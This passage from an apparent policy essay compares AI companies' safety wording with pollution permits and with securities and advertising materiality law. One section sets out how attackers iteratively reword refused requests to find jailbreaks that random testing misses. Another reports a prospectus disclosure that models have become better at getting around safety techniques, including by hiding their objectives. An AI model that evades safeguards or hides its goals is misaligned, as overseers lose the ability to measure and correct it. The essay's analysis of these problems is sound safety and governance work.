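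The rule also sets the baseline. For most plants, it is the average over any 24 consecutive months that the owner picks from the previous ten years, minus any emissions that broke a legal limit. Power plants can go back only five years. Suppose a cement plant averaged 500 tons of sulfur dioxide a year in its busiest two years, six years ago, but only 450 tons recently, and it plans a change that will take it to 520. The increase is 20 tons if measured from the busy years, which is not significant, but 70 tons if measured from recent years, which is well over the threshold. The owner will pick the busy years, as the rule allows. This baseline is generous to industry, but anyone with the plant's records can repeat the calculation, which is impossible when a threshold doesn't specify a baseline.

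The owner needs the answer before building anything, so the calculation uses the highest annual emissions the owner forecasts for the first five years after the change (or ten, for some expansions). If the change does cause a significant increase, it needed a permit whatever the owner predicted. AI companies could adopt the same principle for pre-release tests, so that a model that turns out to give attackers significant help counts as having crossed the threshold from the start.

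### Staying just below the line

A fixed number gives owners a reason to stay slightly under it, either by building a smaller plant or by accepting an enforceable cap. For most types of new plant, the strict rules begin at 250 tons a year of a pollutant, and EPA counts what the plant could emit if it ran at full capacity all year. A plant that could emit 60 pounds an hour for all 8,760 hours of the year has a potential of about 263 tons. If its owner accepts an enforceable limit of 8,000 hours a year, the potential falls to 240 tons and the strict rules don't apply. Regulators call such a plant a "synthetic minor" source.

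The cap reduces pollution only if the owner would otherwise have run the plant for more hours than it allows. It cuts 760 hours of operation from a plant that would have run all year, but almost none from one that would have closed for a month of maintenance anyway.

EPA lets a cap lower a plant's official potential to emit only if regulators can enforce the cap. That condition would be useful in AI safety, where a company may argue that a model is less dangerous than its test scores suggest because only vetted customers can use it. Under EPA's approach, the company could count that restriction only if someone outside the company could enforce it.

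Owners may also be tempted to split their projects. Three changes that each add 39 tons of sulfur dioxide add 117 tons together, but each is below the 40-ton cutoff. EPA adds up a plant's increases and decreases over about five years only after a single project reaches the cutoff, so all three could avoid counting as significant unless regulators treat them as one project. Anthropic's trigger for updating its Risk Reports counts small steps together, but it has no numeric cutoff like the 40 tons.

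### From a healthy river to pounds per day

Water regulators often start from requirements that contain no numbers. Oregon requires its waters to be "of sufficient quality to support aquatic species" without detrimental changes to the life already there. That doesn't tell a city engineer what a sewage plant may discharge, so the state has to work out what the requirement means for each discharge pipe.

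A judgment by the Oregon Court of Appeals shows how. Egan (2026), in *Northwest Environmental Advocates v. Department of Environmental Quality*, describes the permit for the city of Medford's treatment plant, which discharges into the Rogue River. Downstream of the plant, the river had failed Oregon's standard because too much algae was growing there, partly on nitrogen and phosphorus from the plant. The state's regulators turned the standard into limits in four steps:

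- They collected measurements from waterways across Oregon and neighbouring states and took the 25th percentile, the level that a quarter of the measurements fell below. For nitrogen this was 0.470 milligrams per litre, which became the target for the river.
- They measured a fairly undisturbed stretch upstream and found about six parts of nitrogen to one of phosphorus.
- They divided 0.470 by 6 to get a phosphorus target of 0.078. This was looser than the 25th percentile for phosphorus, 0.040, but they reasoned that algae couldn't use the extra phosphorus without more nitrogen.
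- From these targets they set final limits for the plant of 850 pounds of nitrogen and 100 pounds of phosphorus a day, as monthly averages from April to October.

The limits required the plant to cut nitrogen by 75 percent and phosphorus by 80 percent, so it had been discharging roughly 3,400 pounds of nitrogen and 500 pounds of phosphorus a day.

An environmental group challenged nearly every step. It argued that the data came from too wide an area, that the 25th percentile had no scientific connection to the health of this river, and that the regulators should have lowered the nitrogen target instead of raising the phosphorus target. The court upheld the permit in April 2026 without deciding which experts were right. It found that a reasonable person could have reached the regulators' conclusion on the evidence and that the regulators had explained it.

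The group's objection to the percentile had some merit, since there is no natural cutoff between the 25th and the 30th that separates healthy rivers from unhealthy ones. But the regulators made that choice once and published their reasons, which an opponent could challenge in court. After that, the city and its neighbours need only lab results and their dates to check whether the plant complies. Under "sufficiently minimize", OpenAI has to make the same kind of choice again for every model, in private.

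Before setting a limit, the regulator has to decide whether the plant needs one. Federal rules require a limit for any pollutant with a "reasonable potential" to push the water past a standard. In a 1991 manual, EPA gave permit writers a way to calculate whether a pollutant has that potential. They multiply the highest concentration in the plant's samples by a factor that allows for peaks the samples may have missed, which is larger when there are fewer samples. The table uses the manual's factors for a discharge of typical variability, at 99 percent confidence. In this invented example, the highest sample contained 4 micrograms of a metal per litre, the standard is 10, and the river provides no dilution.

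| Number of samples | Factor | Projected peak | Does the plant need a limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.2 | 52.8 | Yes |
| 10 | 3.0 | 12.0 | Yes |
| 20 | 2.3 | 9.2 | No |

A plant owner who wants to avoid a limit therefore has a reason to test more. OpenAI's rule on long-range autonomy gives the company a reason to test less. An AI company could use EPA's method by adding a margin to each dangerous-capability score and shrinking it as the number of tests grows.

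Many states also ban toxic substances "in toxic amounts", which is hard to enforce one chemical at a time. A discharge may contain hundreds of chemicals, some of them unknown, and chemicals that are harmless separately may be poisonous together. So regulators also test the toxicity of the whole effluent. A laboratory keeps water fleas or young minnows in several dilutions of the discharge for about a week and compares their survival, growth and reproduction with those of a group in clean water. If the strongest mixture with no observed effect is 25 percent discharge, the discharge has 100 ÷ 25 = 4 chronic toxic units. If the regulator allows 1 unit in the river, this discharge would be acceptable where the river dilutes it tenfold, to 0.4 units, but not where the river dilutes it only threefold, to 1.3.

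The fleas stand in for everything that lives in the river, and a chemical could harm salmon without harming them. But the test can detect a poison that nobody thought to list. The nearest equivalent for an AI product is to test the model, its filters and its search tools together, as released to the public, because a filter that works well alone may fail when the model can search.

### San Francisco v. EPA

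Until recently, many water permits also contained a catch-all. San Francisco's permit for a sewage plant on the Pacific coast barred the city from contributing to a violation of any applicable water quality standard. The city could follow every specific term of the permit and still violate it if the sea was too dirty. It sued, and on 4 March 2025 the Supreme Court ruled for the city by five votes to four, according to SCOTUSblog's *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency*.

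Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that the Clean Water Act doesn't authorise such "end-result" requirements, which "do not spell out what a permittee must do or refrain from doing". Working out the necessary steps is the regulator's job. He noted that Congress had moved away from regulating by the condition of the water in 1972, after an earlier law that took that approach had worked badly. When several plants discharge into one bay, enforcing an end-result requirement means working backwards from the polluted water to decide which plant is to blame. The Act also protects a discharger that complies with its permit, and that protection means little if the permit makes the discharger answerable for the whole bay.

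The Court did not require a number in every permit. Fredrikson, a law firm, notes that nobody in the case disputed the validity of terms written in words, and that EPA rules sometimes allow permits to require good practices instead of numerical limits. A permit can still require a city to clean its storm drains before the rainy season.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett dissented. The Act refers to "limitations", and she wrote that "even a vague or unreasonable limitation is still a 'limitation'" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025). A discharger could challenge a particular term for being too vague, so the Court did not need to ban all terms of that type. The ruling may slow regulators down, since they now have to work out specific terms for every plant. Jones Day's *US Supreme Court Limits EPA Clean Water Act Permitting Authority* (2025) welcomes the fairer notice to dischargers but warns of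 delayed or refused permits, with about a third of renewals already backlogged.

Regulators have since rewritten many permits. California's regional boards have stopped adding terms that limit the condition of the receiving water, according to Beveridge & Diamond, whose lawyers represented San Francisco. EPA has removed the standard catch-all from its permits in New Hampshire and Massachusetts, and Washington State has dropped a similar ban from its permit for building sites. Medford's new permit had no catch-all either, and the Oregon court relied on the Supreme Court's ruling to hold that removing it didn't unlawfully weaken the permit.

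The old terms haven't disappeared, though. In May 2025, a federal district court in California allowed a citizens' group to enforce one against the city of Sunnyvale. In *Did CCSF Actually Change Anything?*, a post on a blog for companies facing such suits, Jansma (2026) complains that plaintiffs appear to be acting as if the Supreme Court had never ruled.

EPA's own replacement wording is the most useful part of the aftermath for anyone drafting a safety commitment. Its current permit for building sites requires discharges to be "controlled as necessary to meet applicable water quality standards". In EPA's *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System (NPDES) 2027 Issuance of General Permit* (2026), the agency proposed to delete that phrase. Leary and Schaner (2026), in *EPA's Draft 2027 Construction General Permit (CGP)*, set out the conditions that would replace it. Water leaving the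 site must not contain any of the following, if they come from pollutants discharged by the site:

- observable floating, settled or suspended solids
- an observable film, sheen, discoloration or odour
- observable scum, foam or construction debris

A site manager can check for these conditions by sight and smell at the end of the pipe, without knowing anything about the river or the other sites along it. EPA also includes them in the site's routine inspections, and any that an inspector sees must be corrected. The public could comment until 17 September, and the current permit expires in February 2027.

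OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize the associated risks of severe harm" is an end-result term. It describes the outcome OpenAI wants but not what OpenAI must do to achieve it. Blame would also be hard to assign, because an attacker might use three companies' models and a textbook. A promise about the outputs of one company's product avoids that problem, as EPA's new conditions do.

The Supreme Court was interpreting one statute, however, and a company can still promise both specific terms and a general duty. Specific terms cover only the dangers that the drafter thought of. A building site that releases a clear, odourless poison would meet all three of EPA's new conditions, but the old catch-all would have covered it. Drafters in AI safety know less about what could go wrong than EPA knows about sediment from building sites, so they have more reason to back up their specific terms with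 a general duty.

### Training people to judge smoke

What counts as "observable" still depends on who is looking. Air regulators faced this problem more than a century ago, when cities began to ban dense smoke but had no instrument to measure it. In the 1880s Maximilien Ringelmann, a French engineer, drew a set of grids with black lines of increasing thickness, which look like uniform shades of grey from a distance. An inspector stood back from the chart and matched the smoke to a shade from 0 (white) to 5 (black), in steps of 20 percent black. A city could then ban smoke darker than number 2 or 3, and two inspectors would usually agree.

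The chart didn't work well for white smoke. EPA's Method 9, which dates from the 1970s, drops the chart and trains the inspector instead. The inspector estimates opacity, the percentage of the background that the plume hides. The method fixes nearly everything else:

- The inspector stands with the sun behind, looks across the plume at its thickest point, and avoids any part that contains visible steam.
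- Every 15 seconds the inspector glances at the plume and writes down its opacity to the nearest 5 percent.
- The result is the average of 24 readings in a row, which take six minutes.

Inspectors have to pass a test before their readings count. A machine produces 50 plumes, 25 black and 25 white, while a meter inside it measures their true opacity. Inspectors pass if no single reading is wrong by more than 15 percentage points and their average error for each colour is no more than 7.5. They have to retake the test every six months to stay certified.

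EPA also published how much trained observers overestimate. In its trials, the average of 25 readings was too high by less than 7.5 percentage points every time for black smoke and 99 percent of the time for white smoke. If a plant's limit is 20 percent and an inspector records an average of 22, the excess could be observer error, but with an average of 30 it almost certainly isn't. Knowing the size of the error lets a regulator act on human judgment even though it is inexact.

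Companies could train the people who grade AI answers in the same way. A candidate might score 50 answers from 0 to 20 for how much practical help they would give an attacker, and pass if no score was wrong by more than 3 points and the average error was no more than 1.5, which are Method 9's tolerances on a 20-point scale. The correct scores would be harder to establish than in smoke reading, where a meter gives the true opacity. No meter measures harmfulness, so a panel of experts would have to agree on the scores, and if the panel was too lenient, every certified grader would be too. But the graders would be consistent, and an outsider could dispute the panel's scores instead of each grader's.

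### The parts of an enforceable limit

EPA's current rules for building sites include a numerical check on the water that builders pump out of trenches and foundations into sensitive rivers and lakes. The check has seven parts that a drafter can reuse. The right-hand column applies them to an invented AI promise to maintain "safeguards that substantially reduce harmful answers". Every figure in that column is illustrative.

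| Part | Water pumped from a building site | The AI promise, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Turbidity, or cloudiness | Share of weapons-related test requests that get a harmful answer from the public product |
| Number | 50 turbidity units | Below 1 percent |
| Averaging period | One week | One month |
| Test method | At least one sample every day that the pumps run | 299 requests, drawn at random by an outside tester from a pool the company hasn't seen; certified graders score the answers |
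| Records | Test results and checks on the meter | Every request, answer and score, kept for five years |
| Reporting | Weekly averages, sent to EPA each quarter | Number of harmful answers, published within 14 days of the month's end |
| Consequence | Find the cause and correct it | Correct the cause within seven days and pay for a retest; after a second failure, restrict the product to vetted users |

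The rewritten promise needs no baseline because it sets a fixed level. "Substantially reduce" compares the product with the same model without safeguards. If safeguards cut harmful answers from 80 percent to 20 percent, most people would call that a substantial reduction, but one dangerous request in five would still succeed. With a fixed level, the public can see how often dangerous requests might still succeed.

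The number needs evidence that can withstand a challenge. EPA set a national turbidity limit for building sites in 2009, and several parties sued, citing possible flaws in the data behind it. The agency withdrew the limit in 2014 as part of a settlement, according to its *Proposed 2027 CGP Fact Sheet* (2026). An AI company that chose 1 percent would likewise have to explain why. If people made 100,000 weapons-related requests in a month and behaved like the testers, a rate just below 1 percent would mean nearly 1,000 harmful answers, which is surely too many if the answers give detailed help with a pandemic virus.

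An average can hide short bursts of pollution. If a site's turbidity is 20 units on six days and 200 on the seventh, the weekly average is 320 ÷ 7, or about 46, and the site is within the benchmark. An AI product could similarly meet a monthly average despite one terrible weekend. A drafter who wants to prevent this should add a second limit for any single day, though that requires more testing.

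Builders already find daily sampling a burden, and EPA has asked whether weekly samples would be enough on longer jobs if the first few days' results are good. Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Proposes 2027 Construction General Permit for Public Comment* (2026) describes one option, which would let a site switch after three days of continuous pumping. That may be reasonable for muddy water from one trench, but a similar rule would be riskier for an AI product because the company may update it after testing becomes less frequent.

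### Where 299 comes from

Suppose the product gives a harmful answer to exactly 1 percent of the requests in the pool. Each test request then has a 99 percent chance of getting a safe answer. If the requests are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the result of another, these chances multiply, so the chance of no harmful answers in *n* requests is 0.99ⁿ.

The tester wants that chance to be no more than 5 percent, so that a product this bad would rarely pass:

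- 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05
- n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = (−2.9957) ÷ (−0.01005) ≈ 298.1

The tester can only send whole requests, so the number rounds up to 299. If all 299 answers are safe, the tester can state with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent. A product with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to pass.

Good products often fail this test. One with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent, ten times better than required, still has about a 26 percent chance (1 − 0.999²⁹⁹) of producing at least one harmful answer. Over 12 monthly tests, it has a 97 percent chance of failing at least once. The tester can reduce these false alarms by allowing one harmful answer and sending more requests. Reaching the same confidence then takes 473 requests, and the good product's chance of failing falls to about 8 percent a month.

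For this reason, the first consequence in the table is mild. EPA treats its 50-unit threshold the same way. A site that exceeds it violates its permit only if it then fails to look for the cause and correct it. Companies may accept a strict number more readily if crossing it once only starts an investigation, and outsiders can still check whether the investigation took place.

### Attackers who learn

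The calculation assumes that real requests resemble the test requests and that each has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier results. That assumption holds fairly well for mud passing through a filter, but an attacker looks for gaps, rewording requests that the model refuses and reusing whatever works.

Suppose that 1 in every 10,000 ways of phrasing a dangerous request gets past the safeguards. A tester who tries 299 at random has only a 3 percent chance of finding one, so the product will nearly always pass. An attacker whose program tries a new phrasing every two seconds could try 10,000 in about five and a half hours and would probably find one that works. The attacker could then reuse it and succeed almost every time. If the attacker posts it online, thousands of other people can use it the same evening. The product hasn't changed and the test result was correct for the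 pool, but the 1 percent no longer describes the risk to the public.

More random requests won't solve this. For attacks, it is better to measure effort, such as the number of hours skilled people need to find a method that works on most requests. The company could promise that no team of three qualified testers will find one in 40 hours each, while free to learn from every refusal. Only results from different teams are then independent. If ten teams try and all fail, the same arithmetic gives 1 − 0.05^(1/10), so the tester can state with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 26 percent of such teams would succeed. Getting that figure below 1 percent would take 299 teams, which no company is likely to pay for.

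The company can supplement this weak evidence with a limit on its response time, such as a commitment to block any publicly shared method within 48 hours of the first report. Outsiders could check this by trying the method after the deadline. EPA issues its building-site permit for five years at a time, but a list of ways to fool an AI model may be out of date within weeks, so the tester would also have to keep adding new attacks to the pool.

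## "Material" and "misleading": how securities and advertising law test public statements

Securities and advertising law govern what a company says, whereas pollution permits govern what it does. A court can therefore use these laws against a false safety claim even if no regulator has set a limit for the model. American securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about "material" facts. Courts and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, have spent fifty years working out how important a fact must be to count as material.

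### A substantial likelihood and a "substantial premium"

The usual test for "material" comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries owned 34 percent of TSC, and in 1969 the two companies asked TSC's shareholders to approve selling the company to National. Northway, a shareholder, sued because the documents sent to shareholders left out facts about the deal.

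The appeals court had counted a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this bar was too low, because companies that feared lawsuits would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". The Court instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. The fact doesn't have to be one that would change the shareholder's vote.

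"Substantial likelihood" is as vague as "material", but the new wording specifies a reader and a decision, and lawyers can present evidence about both. The Ninth Circuit's *Securities Misrepresentations or Omissions Materiality*, a model instruction for juries in the western states, directs jurors to judge a statement's importance by the circumstances when it was made.

The same case included a dispute over the word "substantial". In the documents, the two companies told TSC's shareholders that an investment bank had judged the terms fair after considering, among other things, the "substantial premium" over the market price. Part of the payment was in warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. The size of the premium depended on the value of the warrants and on which day's share prices were used.

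| Value of a warrant | Date of the other prices | Premium on preferred shares | Premium on common shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.25, the market price | 7 November | 27% | 22% |
| $3.50, the bank's estimate | 7 November | 12% | 2% |
| $3.50, the bank's estimate | 9 October, when the companies set the terms | 19% | 14% |

TSC and National defended the last row, arguing that news of the deal had already pushed up TSC's price by November. The Supreme Court declined to rule, without a trial, that premiums of 19 and 14 percent were insubstantial. It also left for trial whether the documents had led shareholders to expect the larger premium in the top row. The companies could have prevented most of this dispute by printing the percentages and the two assumptions behind them.

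### Probability and magnitude

Some facts concern events that may never happen, such as a merger still under negotiation. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988, reproduced by FindLaw), Basic publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks before agreeing to a takeover at $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. Basic argued for a bright-line rule that talks become material only once the two sides have agreed on the price and structure of the deal.

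The Supreme Court refused to adopt a bright-line rule for materiality. It accepted that a bright line is easier to follow, but said that a rule that made any single fact decisive would cover too much or too little. For uncertain events, it adopted a test that balances the probability of the event against its magnitude.

Suppose a company's shares trade at $20 and merger talks at $46 a share have a 10 percent chance of success. The possible gain is $26 a share, so the expected gain is about $2.60, or 13 percent of the share price. A lawsuit with a 90 percent chance of costing the company 10 cents a share has an expected loss of only 9 cents, less than half a percent of the price. The talks are far more likely to be material, although they will probably fail. The Court set no minimum percentage, and it described balancing probability and magnitude, not multiplying them.

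This test gives too little weight to catastrophes, because investors can lose no more than they paid for their shares. If a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people this year and bankrupting its developer, the expected loss would be one cent per $100 of shares for investors and 100 lives for the public. A lawyer could plausibly call that risk immaterial to investors, even though most other people would consider it important.

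A safety framework that borrows the word "material" from the law should therefore say who a fact has to matter to. Anthropic promises to notify its board promptly if it confirms a breach of its policy that involves a "material safety risk", but it doesn't specify who would be at risk or which decision the information should affect.

### The 5 percent rule of thumb

Accountants long tended to treat an error as immaterial if it changed a company's earnings by less than 5 percent. In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), SEC staff accepted this threshold as a first step but rejected exclusive reliance on it or any other percentage. They told companies to consider the circumstances too.

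The bulletin discusses an overstatement of 4 percent, or two cents a share. Suppose the company earned 50 cents, reported 52, and analysts had expected 51. The error is below 5 percent, but it hides the company's failure to meet expectations. Hiding such a failure is one of nine factors the staff listed that can make a small misstatement material. Others include turning a loss into a profit and raising the managers' pay. The staff also thought investors would care if managers deliberately kept misstatements just below a threshold. AI companies could apply the same reasoning to a model that scores just under a danger threshold after its developer has adjusted the test.

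Companies have since used the flexible standard to excuse large errors as well. *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, by Acito, Burks and Johnson, examines 108 cases in which the SEC asked a company to explain how it had assessed an error's materiality. Most of the companies had called their errors immaterial. In about half of the explanations, the company acknowledged that the error had changed earnings by at least 23.7 percent in some period. Managers often argued that earnings had been abnormally low, which made the percentage look large. The researchers found 17 to 26 percent of those arguments suspect, but the SEC challenged none of them. It challenged about 16 percent of the explanations overall.

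The SEC tends to ask about errors that aren't obviously trivial, so these cases overrepresent difficult errors and don't show how companies treat ordinary ones. They do show that SEC staff wanted companies to look beyond 5 percent to catch small errors that mattered, and that managers used the same freedom to explain away big ones. A drafter who wants only the stricter effect could write that a result above the number always counts and one below it may still count.

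The Supreme Court rejected another numerical test in *Matrixx v. Siracusano*. Matrixx sold a cold remedy, Zicam, and had received reports that some users had lost their sense of smell. It argued that the reports were immaterial because there were too few to be statistically significant. Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws* (2011) explains that the Court held the reports were material in light of what Matrixx had said about Zicam's safety. Doctors and regulators act on evidence that falls short of statistical significance, so a reasonable investor may too. The Court added that a few complaints aren't automatically material, and that materiality depends on their source, content and context. A company that publicly calls its model safe could likewise have to disclose a handful of serious incidents, even if they prove nothing about the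 failure rate.

The SEC does use numeric thresholds in some places. Under Item 103 of Regulation S-K, part of its disclosure rules, a listed company must report an environmental case brought by a government unless it reasonably expects to pay less than $300,000. The company may choose a higher cutoff, up to $1 million or 1 percent of its current assets, whichever is lower, if it discloses the figure.

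A $300,000 penalty would hardly affect the share price of a company worth billions. The threshold works because it is low and only triggers disclosure, so investors can decide how much the case matters. An AI company could similarly promise to report every case in which a model enters an outside system without permission, whatever the damage.

### "Meaningful" warnings

Since 1995, a federal statute has protected companies from investors' lawsuits over forecasts that turn out to be wrong. A company gets this protection if "meaningful cautionary statements" accompany the forecast and identify important factors that could change the result. Congress did not define "meaningful", so the courts have had to separate useful warnings from boilerplate, standard text copied from one document to the next.

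In *Harris v. Ivax* (1999), a maker of generic drugs had published hopeful forecasts and then reported a quarterly loss of $179 million, including a $104 million reduction in the recorded value of businesses it had bought. Ivax had warned investors about several dangers, such as competition, but not about this kind of loss. The federal appeals court in Atlanta still ruled for the company, reasoning that its warnings covered risks "of a significance similar to that actually realized" and didn't have to predict exactly what would go wrong.

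*Slayton v. American Express* (2010) set a stricter standard. American Express had lost $182 million on risky bonds in the first quarter of 2001 and told investors in May that it expected losses for the rest of the year to be "substantially lower". In July it announced a further charge of $826 million. It had warned that the market for such bonds might deteriorate, but kept the same wording after learning of new trouble in its own portfolio. The appeals court in New York found the warning too vague to be meaningful. American Express won anyway, because the statute also protects a forecast if investors can't show that the company knew it was false.

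The two cases suggest that a warning is more likely to be meaningful if it describes a problem specific to the company, changes when the facts change, and could not be copied unchanged into a competitor's document. Courts have also held that a company can mislead investors by warning that something "could" happen when it already has. A reader could apply the same checks to the limitations section of a system card by comparing it with the previous model's card.

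### Vague praise and honest opinions

Courts call vague praise "puffery" and generally don't allow investors or customers to sue over it, reasoning that no reasonable person relies on a company's claim to be "world-class" or "deeply committed to safety". This gives companies a reason to avoid precision. An investor can disprove a company's claim that staff review 95 percent of urgent alerts within an hour by showing that the real figure was 60 percent, but may have nothing to disprove if the company says only that its monitoring is "robust".

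Massey Energy, a coal company, had told investors that safety came first and published injury rates to support the claim. After an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010, investors alleged that the rates were false, and a federal judge let the case proceed. It later settled for $265 million. The injury rates gave the investors a factual claim to challenge, which a slogan alone might not have done.

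A slogan can still mislead if the company knows facts that contradict it. After the first 737 MAX crash, in 2018, Boeing said the model was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". An internal review had already found a continuing safety problem with the plane's flight-control software. In 2022 the SEC accused Boeing of misleading investors, and the company paid $200 million without admitting or denying the findings.

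Companies also try to protect themselves with the words "we believe". In *Omnicare* (2015), a pharmacy company had said it believed its contracts were legal, and the government later sued over some of them. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false merely because it proves wrong, but that it can mislead if it implies a basis the speaker doesn't have. An investor who reads that a company believes its conduct is lawful will assume that it has consulted a lawyer and that its lawyers haven't told it the opposite. The company doesn't have to disclose every fact that points the other way.

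OpenAI phrased a claim this way in September, when it said it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Under *Omnicare*, an investor could not win just by showing that the safeguards later failed. The investor could have a case if OpenAI had not tested them, or if its own reviewers had advised against the release and it had not disclosed this. The decision therefore makes part of a vague statement checkable. Even if nobody can say what "sufficiently" requires, an outsider with the records can find out what the company knew and how it investigated.

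### When a "substantial majority" is 60 percent

Advertising law contains one of the few qualifiers defined by an exact number. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, publishes *Green Guides* for environmental claims. They allow a company to call a product "recyclable" without further explanation if a "substantial majority" of consumers or communities where it is sold have access to suitable recycling facilities. The guides define "substantial majority" here as at least 60 percent.

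If the share is 58 percent, the seller has to warn on the label that the buyer's area may lack a facility. The further the share falls, the stronger the warning should be. This is a good design for AI claims because a company that narrowly misses the threshold can still make a claim if it gives readers more information. For example, a developer could be allowed to say without qualification that its safeguards stop "nearly all" attacks if testers succeed less than 1 percent of the time, and otherwise be required to print the testers' success rate.

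The guides are not binding, so the FTC still has to prove that a particular advertisement is deceptive. The 60 percent figure measures access to recycling, so a bottle can pass even if most of its buyers throw it in the trash. The same problem would arise if an AI company counted how many of its products have a filter instead of how often the filter works.

American regulators have brought cases over AI under general rules against deception. In 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. According to the FTC, independent tests found that the tool was right only 53 percent of the time on general text. The FTC expects advertisers to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it.

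Claims about safety are harder to prosecute because they are seldom this exact. On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled people about ChatGPT's safety and failed to disclose known risks. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want penalties, damages and changes to the product. Some also want limits on developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values. OpenAI pointed to its parental controls and other protections for young users. These cases could show how courts treat a general impression of safety when it misleads users, who can suffer much worse harm than investors' financial losses.

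### Anthropic's reasonable researcher

Anthropic uses its own version of the materiality test to decide whether a Risk Report is "significantly redacted". The table compares it with the test in *Northway*.

| Part of the test | *Northway* | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Whose view counts | A reasonable shareholder | A reasonable external safety researcher |
| What the information is for | Deciding how to vote | Evaluating the overall level of risk |
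| How likely it must be to matter | A "substantial likelihood" | Not stated |
| Further condition | None | A reader of the public version "could not meaningfully assess" whether they agree |
| Who decides | A judge or jury | The Responsible Scaling Officer, chief executive, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Who benefits from doubt | Shareholders | Not stated |

Anthropic chose a safety researcher as its reader, which suits its purpose better than a shareholder because a researcher cares about harm to the public as well as to the company. Like the Supreme Court, Anthropic wrote "would" rather than "might". But its test is harder to meet, because a critic has to show that readers could not judge the conclusions without the missing fact, in addition to showing that the fact mattered, as a shareholder must.

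METR's October review illustrates the difference. The examples that Anthropic withheld from the public lowered the reviewers' opinion of its monitoring, which is good evidence that a reasonable researcher would consider them important. But the reviewers still agreed that the risk was low, so Anthropic could argue that readers of the public version could reach a sound view without them. That argument would fail under *Northway*, because an omitted fact can be material without changing the reader's decision.

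Any one of the four decision-makers can decide that a report is significantly redacted, and at least 200 employees see the full version and can object. These checks are useful, but all four decision-makers belong to Anthropic's own governance. The company could test its judgment by giving the public version to one group of outside researchers and the full version to another, then comparing their risk ratings. A wide gap would show that the redactions mattered, though small groups could miss a real difference.

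### What Anthropic's stock listing changes

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and began trading on 19 November. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). Warnings fill about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026). They include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and the possibility that no insurer could cover the damage from an AI disaster.

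Warnings can run to many pages without being meaningful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls most of the text in such filings "repetitious boilerplate" and thinks Anthropic's plays down the danger. But some passages are specific. Anthropic discloses that its models write a growing share of its code and do some of its safety research, and that they have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. It adds that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline as a result". A competitor could not truthfully make the same disclosure unless its models did these things too.

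The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) refers to the company's "commitment" to AI safety and responsibility. A court would probably treat that word as puffery. The cover also notes that the SEC has not judged whether the prospectus is accurate, so investors can't take the filing as official approval of its safety claims.

Investors who bought in the offering can sue over a material false statement in the registration statement without proving that Anthropic meant to deceive them. The protection Congress gave forecasts in 1995 does not cover initial public offerings, although courts may still consider specific warnings. But these investors can recover only their losses, and the shares closed their first day 17 percent above the offer price.

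For statements outside the registration statement, including those in system cards and Risk Reports, investors generally have to prove that the company knew it was misleading them or was reckless. Fraud rules also applied to sales of Anthropic's shares before the listing, and the main change since then is that investors can more easily sue in practice. In *Basic*, the Supreme Court let investors presume that a public falsehood had affected the market price, so thousands could sue together without each proving that they had read the statement. That presumption requires an active public market, which Anthropic's shares now have.

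A broken promise is not necessarily fraud. If Anthropic promises to delay a model and later changes its mind, investors would have to show that it never meant to keep the promise or misled them about it afterwards. A false description of current practice is easier to challenge. Anthropic's policy helps by requiring its Risk Reports to describe the safeguards already in place. The company also promises to keep to those descriptions or report noteworthy deviations.

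Shareholders are the ones who gain the power to sue, and their losses are financial. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, argues that AI needs a second prospectus about the risks to everyone else. The listing may also make the existing public documents less informative. The main fraud rule punishes false statements and half-truths but not pure silence, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2024, so a cautious lawyer could advise Anthropic to replace figures with adjectives or leave them out. Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, so outsiders can check whether the reports issued after the listing contain fewer numbers than the one from August.

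## Who decides whether the words were met: companies, reviewers and the law

Someone inside an AI company decides what its safety policy requires before an investor or a regulator can challenge a release. At Anthropic, that is mainly the Responsible Scaling Officer, who interprets the policy, approves decisions to develop or release models, and receives reports that the company has broken its own rules. The officer and the chief executive make the "ultimate determination" of whether a Risk Report is adequate. In most cases, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of that determination afterwards.

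The person who interprets a word can therefore also approve the release that depends on it. Anthropic has some checks on this. Employees can report a suspected violation anonymously or go to an executive who doesn't report to the officer. The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports, including those the company could not substantiate. In February 2026 Anthropic also gave staff a way to ask informally about a possible violation. This helps when the wording is vague, because an employee who isn't sure what "significantly" requires may not want to start with an accusation.

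OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews whether safeguards sufficiently minimize risk and can recommend release, more testing or stronger protections, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The company's leadership can approve or reject the advice. A board committee oversees those decisions, and the board can reverse them.

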